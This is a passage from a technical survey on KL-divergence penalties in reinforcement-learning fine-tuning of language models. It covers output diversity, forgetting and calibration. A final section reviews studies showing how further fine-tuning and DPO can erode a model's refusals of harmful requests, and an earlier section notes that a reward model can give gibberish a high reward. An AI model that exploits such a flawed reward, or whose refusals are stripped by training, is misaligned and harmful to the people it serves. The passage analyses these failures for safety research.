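*Whatever Remains Must Be True* reports a similar loss in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. After GRPO training without a penalty, the model did much better than the original with one attempt per problem, but worse with 16. Given 256 attempts at each of 200 test problems, the trained model failed on 24 that the original solved, and solved only 3 that the original did not. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

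With a reward model, whether diversity falls depends on how it is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO. The variety of the model's word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, but its diversity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

### Forward KL on stored answers

Li and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on using either a reverse KL penalty or no penalty. Their method, DPH-RL, uses forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It also splits the training questions into two groups.

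Before training, the initial model answers each question eight times. Questions that it gets right at least six times (seven for Qwen models) form a "near-perfect" set, and the others form an exploration set. The model then answers each near-perfect question once more, and only the questions it gets right stay in the set.

The method trains on exploration questions using ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. For questions the model answers almost perfectly, it uses no reward, only a divergence loss on the stored answers. Each update combines 2,048 new answers with 256 stored ones, and training doesn't require running a reference model.

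With forward KL, this loss amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, so it always pushes a stored answer's probability up. The Jensen-Shannon loss pulls that probability back towards its original value, whether it has risen or fallen.

The table shows the Llama results. Spider is a set of database questions from other domains. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. None of the models was trained on mathematics in this experiment.

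| Method | BIRD, single attempt (%) | BIRD, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) | Mathematics, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
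| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On the training task, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally on both measures, and every trained model has a lower pass@16 than the initial model. The advantage of DPH-RL is that it preserved the model's mathematical ability, with either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, while the model trained with reverse KL lost 12 points in mathematics.

When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics directly, the differences were smaller. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.0% pass@k and 40.6% accuracy per attempt with reverse KL, 70.4% and 41.4% with forward KL, and 70.7% and 42.3% with Jensen-Shannon. Llama's pass@k fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL but only to 54.4% with forward KL, though its accuracy per attempt barely improved with any method. For a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, Jensen-Shannon raised pass@16 on BIRD from 79.8% to 81.9% while GRPO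 lowered it to 78.8%, but that test did not include reverse KL.

In a smaller experiment that looked at variety directly, the researchers built a model that answered database questions in five styles and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with the reverse KL penalty, most outputs used a single style. Forward KL preserved considerably more of the styles.

### What else changed with the direction

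The comparison between reverse KL and DPH-RL changes the training data as well as the divergence. The reverse KL run applied the reward to newly generated answers to all questions, while DPH-RL did this only for the harder questions and trained on stored correct answers to the rest.

The baseline may have had a forward KL gradient rather than a reverse one. Li and colleagues describe it as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation, whose k3 penalty acts as forward KL. If the baseline used k3, both methods applied a forward KL gradient, the baseline to text from the current policy and the other method to stored text from the initial model.

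The α = 0.2 run helps separate the two changes, because it uses the stored answers with a divergence close to reverse KL. Its mathematics average was 9.5 points higher than the reverse KL baseline's, and switching to forward KL added another 3.1. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore seems to come from the stored answers and the split. On Spider, however, pass@16 was 0.5 points lower in the α = 0.2 run than in the baseline, and switching to forward KL raised it by 5.6.

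Even that 5.6-point rise may reflect a stronger penalty. All the α-divergence and forward KL runs gave the divergence a weight of 0.01, but the penalty's strength at a given weight depends on the divergence. If a stored answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the gradient on its log-probability, before weighting, is 0.29 for α = 0.2, 0.43 for α = 0.5, 0.66 for α = 0.8 and 1 for forward KL. Spider pass@16 rises in the same order, at 80.1%, 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7%. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, raising the weight alone from 0.01 to 0.2 improved pass@16 from 80.8% to 84.1%.

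Li and colleagues tried stronger reverse KL penalties but settled on a weight of 0.01 because weights above 0.02 did no better than DAPO on BIRD. That is a reasonable way to tune a model for BIRD, but the methods differ mainly in what the model forgets on tasks other than BIRD.

The amount of rehearsal also matters. One Jensen-Shannon version stored answers only to questions the model got right all eight times. Its near-perfect set held 692 of the 8,958 questions, and Spider pass@16 reached 87.2%. Using every question for both rewards and rehearsal raised BIRD pass@16 to 76.6%, above the initial model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. The experiments don't include a run that keeps the split and the stored answers but sets α close to zero, at several weights.

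### Why a larger β may not bring solutions back

*ARMOR* tests the usual penalty late in training. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, began to fall, then resumed from the best checkpoint with that checkpoint as the reference. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. Setting β to 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving.

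Over 100 further steps, a larger β reduced reverse KL sharply, but forward KL fell much more slowly. This difference partly follows from the definitions of the two divergences. *ARMOR* attributes the slower fall in forward KL to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL.

That explanation is doubtful because the main runs, which used k3 in the loss, declined in the same way as runs with k2, even though k3 acts as forward KL and k2 as reverse KL. Both estimators use the policy's own samples. A solution that the policy no longer produces will not appear in those samples, so neither estimator can do much to restore it.

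The remedy in *ARMOR* fits this reading because it also changes the data. It drops the KL penalty and replaces one of the 16 answers in each group with a correct answer from the reference model, which was enough to stop the decline. Further changing the method to optimise a mixture of the policy and the reference also raised accuracy. After 200 more steps, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks had risen from 40.6% to 45.8% and pass@16 from 60.5% to 62.3%, with about 25% more text generation.

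In the Lean experiments in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, every run samples from the current policy and trains toward the filtered model, and only the choice of divergence varies. With divergences near KL(policy‖target), the results resembled GRPO's. With those closer to KL(target‖policy), pass@256 was the highest of any method, but single-attempt accuracy was lower. One of these settings made 3 solvable problems unsolvable, compared with 24 for GRPO.

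GRPO with an ordinary penalty at β = 0.1 also lost only 3, though its pass@k was lower than the new method's. A strong penalty in the usual form can therefore prevent much of the loss if a developer accepts a smaller gain in accuracy, but many developers do not. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, have no KL penalty towards a reference. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it.

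### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Because neither direction of KL changes the ideal ratio between equally rewarded answers, GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few lines to the training loop:

1. Sample a batch of responses and set a threshold τ for a good reward.
2. Among the responses that reach τ, choose as the anchor z the one that the reference model considers most likely.
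3. Give each response y that reaches τ the reward r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

In the earlier three-answer example with β = 0.1, A and B are both good, but A is six times as likely under the reference. A becomes the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to 1.18. Under reverse KL, the ideal policy gives A and B half the probability each, and the bad answer C appears about once in 88,000 attempts. Under an exact forward KL penalty, the same rewards would overshoot and make B more likely than A, with 31% for A, 67% for B and 2.5% for C.

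The reverse KL penalty on a response y is β · log π_θ(y) − β · log π_ref(y). The bonus cancels the second term for every response above the threshold, which leaves a reward for entropy among those responses.

This is safe if a checker decides which answers are good. But a reward model can be wrong, and the missing term would have kept out strange text. If the reward model scores a gibberish string above τ, and the reference gives that string a probability of 10^(−12), MARA raises its reward to 2.7 points above A's. The ideal policy would then produce it as often as the best real answer. But training would still have to sample the string before the policy could learn to repeat it.

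GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task. Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run with ordinary KL penalties collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to output. Many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often. Across checkpoints, MARA matched ordinary training in correctness and exceeded it in diversity with both directions of KL.

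The chat experiment is closer to preference training. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and tested it on creative questions. MARA builds on RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, so RLOO is the natural baseline. "Distinct answers" is the average number of functionally different answers to a question.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from another model | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
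|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25. MARA with forward KL exceeds RLOO by about two standard errors of the difference, while the gain with reverse KL could easily be due to chance. Semantic diversity stayed below the original model's in every case. No run used forward KL with ordinary rewards, so it is unclear how much of the 4.62 comes from MARA.

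In a drug-discovery test, MARA found slightly more high-reward molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, but they were not more structurally varied.

### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

The collapse in the "1 or 2" task probably went further than the objective required, since the optimal policy would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of collapse to how the policy changes during training.

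Suppose each outcome i has its own logit, and training maximises expected reward without a penalty. The logit then changes at the rate p_i · a_i, where p_i is the outcome's probability and a_i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. It follows that

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger update because the policy samples it more often. In the three-answer example, if the policy follows this equation exactly, the ratio of A to B rises from 6 to about 33 by the time C has fallen to 1%. The drift then slows because the advantages of A and B approach zero as mistakes disappear.

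The paper states that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. This claim is too strong, because the derivation has no KL term and a reverse KL penalty gives the objective an optimum where the ratio is still 6. With a small β, though, the penalty may correct the drift too slowly to matter.

The proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose a group of 16 has twelve As, two Bs and two Cs, each with a reward of 1. Each A then gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B or C gets 1/0.125, or 8, so each outcome receives 16 in total. A lower limit on the share keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. Without a KL penalty, the outcome probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards.

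The main test was HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions. The score is the share of all valid solutions that the model finds, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO (%) | GRPO with inverse probability scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal graphs, with the lower limit at 0.2, recovery was 42.0% for groups of 8, 43.9% for 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64.

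The molecule results are less convincing. On one task, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules with a reward above 0.85, while REINVENT found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT with the same reward function and threshold, so either the setups differ or the baseline was weak.

It is also hard to apply this method to preference data. The program has to detect when two responses reach the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph but hard for an essay. If all 16 essays in a group count as different, each has a share of 1/16, so every reward is multiplied by the same number. GRPO's normalisation then removes this scaling.

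### Equal data and equal reward

A fair test of any of these methods would use the same source of training data as the baseline and compare the models at similar reward.

| Comparison | Same data source? | Similar reward? | Diversity or retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPH-RL forward KL and reverse KL, BIRD | No | Yes | pass@16 of 71.6% and 71.8% |
| The same two models, mathematics | No | Yes, on the training task | 60.98% and 48.45% |
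| ARMOR and DAPO | No | No, ARMOR's is higher | pass@16 of 62.3% and 60.5% |
| Lean, near KL(target‖policy) and GRPO | Yes | No, GRPO's is higher | 3 and 24 problems lost |
| MARA forward KL and RLOO | Yes | Yes | 4.62 and 3.88 distinct answers |
| Inverse probability scaling and GRPO | Yes | Unclear | 44–90% and 10–32% of solutions found |

Only MARA meets both conditions, in one experiment on a small model. The evidence for changing the reward is therefore better controlled, but the size of the effect in preference training is uncertain. The evidence for forward KL comes mainly from retention outside the training task, where the effect is large but the stored answers probably account for much of it.

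### Credit and blame for forgetting

Research that compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning is more favourable to reverse KL. In one study that Lambert describes, models learned to navigate with compass directions and were then tested on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore appears to protect the abilities that the DPH-RL paper says it destroys.

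The two claims concern different divergences:

| Divergence from | Reverse | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| The new task's target | KL(π_θ‖target): reinforcement learning with a penalty | KL(target‖π_θ): supervised fine-tuning |
| The reference model | KL(π_θ‖π_ref): the usual penalty | KL(π_ref‖π_θ): the alternative penalty |

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) studies the top row. In a simulation, a policy started with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task, and training had to move the second peak. Minimising KL(policy‖target) moved it while largely preserving the old peak. Minimising KL(target‖policy) to the same level of success drew probability away from the old peak, reducing overlap with the old distribution by 0.12.

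Reinforcement learning and supervised training also have different targets. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own words 40% of the time, correctly in a textbook's words 1% of the time, and wrongly the other 59%. Reinforcement learning might change these shares to 97%, 2% and 1%, while supervised training on the textbook might change them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but their reverse KL from the original is 0.83 nats after reinforcement learning and 4.42 after supervised training. The forward KL is 2.04 and 3.84 nats, respectively. Reinforcement learning can stay closer to the original because it builds on answers the model already gives.

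That distance predicts forgetting well. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting followed the same curve for supervised training and reinforcement learning when plotted against KL from the original model, measured on the new task. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for this fit. When the researchers used supervised training to copy the distribution that reinforcement learning had reached, the resulting model had the same balance of accuracy on the new task and forgetting.

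*Retaining by Doing* attributes the protection against forgetting in these comparisons to on-policy data. The penalty towards the reference does not explain it. Supervised training only on answers from the initial model did not prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at every epoch reduced it substantially. DPH-RL also uses stored answers from the initial model, but combines them with reinforcement learning on newly generated answers.

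Reinforcement learning can therefore forget less than supervised fine-tuning but more than reinforcement learning with rehearsal. If drift on the new task drives forgetting, a KL penalty should reduce forgetting, yet the SQL model with the reverse KL penalty did worse on mathematics than the models without one. Lambert writes the measure in *RL's Razor* as KL from the original model to the trained one, which is forward KL, and *ARMOR* found that the usual penalty reduces forward KL only slowly. That could explain why the penalty gave little protection, but not why it made the forgetting worse.

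## How do these choices affect calibration?

In the experiments that varied β, a stronger KL penalty limited how much calibration got worse. But the penalty pulls the policy towards its reference, so it helps little if the reference is badly calibrated. The effect of the penalty's direction is much less clear, because no experiment has separated it from the penalty's strength.

### Three meanings of calibration

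A model's answer probabilities are calibrated when they match how often those answers are right. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability of each letter directly. On an open question, the model may split the probability of one answer between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

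Calibration of stated confidence concerns the confidence a model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". This can differ from how consistently the model answers. For example, a model can give the same answer in all 50 samples and still write that it is only 60% sure.

A model can be well calibrated on facts and still give only the majority opinion. ECE can't measure this because questions of opinion have no right answer, but researchers can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of opinion in a population. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes "preference collapse", in which the model favours the chosen response more strongly than the annotators did. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF models express a narrow range of political views. Soft Preference Learning, the method with a separate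 entropy weight, addresses this problem.

### How rewards cause overconfidence

Under reverse KL, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalises. If the reward is unrelated to correctness, this reweighting makes the policy more confident without making it more accurate.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The reference gives one of them a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A reward model then scores one answer 0.3 points above the other, but its choice is unrelated to which answer is right. On half of the questions it favours the answer the reference prefers, and on the other half it favours the alternative. With β = 0.1, the ideal policies are:

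| Answer the reward favours | Share right | Probability under reverse KL | Probability under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's preferred answer | 0.70 | 0.979 | 0.920 |
| The alternative | 0.30 | 0.896 | 0.793 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 50% under either penalty, while ECE rises to 0.44 under reverse KL and 0.36 under forward KL. Forward KL has the lower ECE only because it constrains the policy more strongly at the same β. Raising β to about 0.15 under reverse KL gives about the same average reward and the same ECE as forward KL at β = 0.1. With more than two answers or unequal reward gaps, the two directions could still differ in calibration at equal reward.

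In the same example, a reward gap of 0.3 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^3, or about 20. This extra confidence is justified if the reward model picks the right answer 95% of the time, independently of the reference's mistakes. If it picks the right answer only 73% of the time, the odds should rise by a factor of 2.7, which requires β = 0.3. At that accuracy, a smaller β makes the policy overconfident and a larger one makes it underconfident.

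Even a reward that checks correctness can cause overconfidence. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and its preferred answer is right for 60% of them while an alternative is right for the other 40%. A calibrated model gives the preferred answer 60% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.52, but always giving that answer would earn 0.60. With a reverse KL penalty toward the calibrated model and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the preferred answer 92% of the time, although it is still right only 60% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so abstaining earns nothing.

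Supervised training, by contrast, penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 in the two-answer case. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with some theoretical support, that pretraining makes such loss-reducing adjustments when they are easy to learn.

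### Measurements since GPT-4

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had made GPT-4's calibration worse. Xiao and colleagues identify this as the first observation of the problem. Later work has found the same pattern in many open models.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Reasoning step by step also harmed calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident rather than overconfident.

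Xiao and colleagues measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 14% to 20% on multiple-choice questions after preference training. Further fine-tuning, including supervised training on correct answers, reduced these errors to between 2% and 7%.

The largest increases come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, who compared base and instruction-tuned models on about 22,000 factual questions:

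| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 |

These numbers depend partly on the method. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a four-token answer with a total probability of 0.5 scores 0.84. The instruction-tuned models also received a chat prompt that the base models did not. In a separate test without the chat format, three instruction-tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors (at least 95% confidence) as their base models.

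Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama-3.1-8B model through its training stages. Of the answers with at least 95% confidence, about 4% were wrong for the base model, 8% after SFT, 12% after DPO and 13% after training with verifiable rewards. Overconfidence therefore increased during SFT, and preference training increased it further.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training with verifiable rewards raised the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 from 0.312 to 0.362. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, GRPO and DPO, and found that SFT restored calibrated confidence, while GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making more answers correct. None of these comparisons varied the KL penalty.

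### A bound on the change in calibration

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a KL penalty to help. For a policy and its reference, their theorem states that

ECE(π_θ) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ E_x[ 2√(2 · KL) ],

where the average runs over prompts. The proof first bounds the change in calibration error by four times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality then says that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for KL in either direction and gives no reason to prefer one.

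The bound is useful only for very small changes. ECE cannot exceed 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 when the KL is 0.125 nats on every prompt. To guarantee that ECE rises by no more than 0.1, the KL would have to be at most 0.00125 nats. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 and 10 nats for whole responses. The KL between distributions over short answers can be much smaller, but moving a two-answer probability from 0.7 to 0.979, as in the example above, already takes 0.27 nats.

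The proof also has a gap. ECE pools all questions on which the model has the same confidence, but the proof uses an error calculated separately for each question, which can be large even when ECE is zero. Suppose the reference gives both answers to every two-way question a probability of 0.5. Its ECE is zero, because a sampled answer is right half of the time. Now suppose a policy gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.51 every time. Its answers with a confidence of 0.51 are always wrong and those with 0.49 are always right, so its ECE is 0.51. The KL is only 0.0002 nats, for which the theorem limits the rise in ECE to 0.04. The theorem therefore does not hold for ECE as usually defined, although this policy is contrived and an evaluator who put 0.49 and 0.51 in the same group would find almost no error.

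### Experiments that vary β

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH with f-DPO, at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Calibration error rose during training, but less when β was larger.

The test treated each preference pair as a two-way prediction, with probabilities calculated from the model's scores for the chosen and rejected strings. It did not involve factual answers. A model that is well calibrated in this sense predicts how often annotators prefer a response, which is closer to matching their opinions than to estimating whether a factual claim is correct.

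The experiment included reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and three α-divergences, but Wang and colleagues draw conclusions only about β. Comparing the divergences at equal β would not isolate the effect of KL direction, because the gradient of the forward-KL loss on a preference pair vanishes much sooner.

Huang and colleagues both varied β and measured factual calibration. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The ECE was 0.389 at β = 0.05, 0.377 at 0.10 and 0.370 at 0.20. The effect is in the same direction as in Wang and colleagues' result, but it is small. In a closely matching test, the model had an ECE of 0.357 before DPO, so DPO added only about 0.03 even with the weakest penalty. Most of the miscalibration was already in the reference model, and a KL penalty towards that model could not remove it.

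SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 0.390 in that test, but it differs from DPO in other ways, so the missing reference may not be the cause.

Longer training did more damage. Over ten epochs, in a test with a different protocol, DPO's ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Huang and colleagues stop training on a pair once its DPO margin reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model is uncertain. With this change, ECE rose only to 0.363 and accuracy did not fall. A fixed ceiling worked almost as well in a smaller test. Forward-KL f-DPO might also preserve calibration simply by training less.

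Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Where to Look* (2026), models explored a scene and had to decide when they had reached a target viewpoint. False stops rose from 2.4% before GRPO training to 10.9% after training with β = 0.05 and 23.5% with β = 0.01. These error rates do not measure whether the models' probabilities were calibrated.

### Rewarding calibration directly

A developer can also put calibration in the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward from earlier work,

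R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence the model states. If the model is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 95% earns 0.24 and stating 100% earns 0.20. The best policy is to state the true probability.

A penalty meant to prevent overconfidence can encourage it if it has the wrong form. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between the probability of the selected answer and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For answers that are right 60% of the time, this penalty averages 0.48 at 60% confidence but only 0.40 at 100%, so it would favour overconfidence.

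When training rewards calibration, a strong KL penalty can be harmful. Suppose the reference model outputs "95%" in 99% of its responses and "60%" in the other 1%, and the true figure is 60%. Under reverse KL with the squared-error reward, the ideal policy outputs "60%" only 3% of the time at β = 0.1, but more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01. Training also has to sample the more accurate figure before reinforcing it, which is difficult if the reference model almost never outputs it.

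### How to test direction and placement

An experiment on KL direction should start from a reference model that is well calibrated on factual questions, so that any loss of calibration can be measured. It could then train policies on the same preference reward, with k2 in the loss for reverse KL and k3 in the loss for forward KL.

Each version would need several values of β and several random seeds to compare ECE at matched reward and at matched divergence, as in the test proposed earlier for f-DPO. The questions should be new to the policy, and the prompts and the method of measuring confidence should be the same for every version. Reporting accuracy alongside ECE would show whether a lower ECE came from better confidence estimates or from more correct answers.

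Researchers could test the effect of placement by comparing policies trained with k1 in the reward and policies trained with k2 in the loss, again matching them on reward. Both methods penalise reverse KL.

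## Do KL constraints keep a model refusing harmful requests?

A KL constraint helps a model keep refusing harmful requests if the reference model already refuses them and the constraint covers the prompts and tokens that determine whether the model refuses. DPO's implicit constraint can fail to preserve refusals. In one experiment, DPO training meant to strengthen refusals cut a model's refusal rate by more than half. The constraints that have worked best come mostly from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

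### Why refusals are fragile

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They found that making an unaligned model more likely to open with a simple refusal phrase made it about as safe as an aligned one. But safety quickly breaks down if the response opens in any other way. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise report that aligned models barely differ from the base model at later token positions.

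A KL constraint can easily miss a change in only a few tokens. Suppose an aligned model starts a refusal with a probability of 98%, and fine-tuning lowers this to 2% without changing any later prediction. The KL divergence at the first token is 3.7 nats in either direction. Averaged over a 200-token response, that is 0.019 nats per token, and a slight drift in wording throughout the response could produce the same average. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that constrains the initial tokens in particular, which in effect makes β depend on token position.

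Refusals also use a narrow set of phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two instruction-tuned models 1,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of responses to the ordinary instructions and over 20% of responses to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

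Zhang and colleagues argue that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it would learn any other fixed string. In their tests, a model learned to reproduce a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, both within roughly 100 steps. They then trained some models to respond to harmful requests with hard refusals and others with natural responses that address the particular request, and continued fine-tuning the models on other data. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses.

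| Safety training data | Type of response | After safety training (%) | After further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | Hard refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | Natural | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| SORRY-Bench (Mistral-7B) | Hard refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (Mistral-7B) | Natural | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | Hard refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| BeaverTails | Natural | 35.1 | 60.6 |

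The models trained on natural responses were safer both before and after further fine-tuning, but they did not always lose less safety during it. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 points with natural responses and 26 with hard refusals. On Mistral, it rose by about 60 points with either. The models trained on natural responses clearly retained more safety only in the BeaverTails runs. Much of the final difference therefore existed before further fine-tuning began.

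### When preference training weakens refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more often, though both already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred over non-refusals, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, using 85% of the prompts.

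On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

The cause was likelihood displacement, in which training shifts probability from the chosen response to responses outside the pair. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO made both refusals less likely, and the probability shifted to harmful answers.

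The same thing happens when the responses are single words. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It multiplies its hidden embedding, a list of numbers representing the text so far, by a vector for each possible next token. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, which cancels much of what the two tokens have in common. Take an invented example with one dimension for negation and one for emphasis:

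- "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0).
- The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1).
- A step in that direction changes the scores by −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes".

"No" moves ahead of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. (DPO also changes the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up to some extent.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l for the same sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

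CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the earlier gradient condition, where the chosen response becomes less likely when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². Hidden embeddings take much less compute than gradients because they need only one pass through the dataset.

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different score. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in groups with low scores. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

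Filtering the data by this score was the most effective remedy that used the original pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

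High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two harmful answers. Training on either type alone reproduced the fall in refusals. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by pairing a refusal with a harmful answer.

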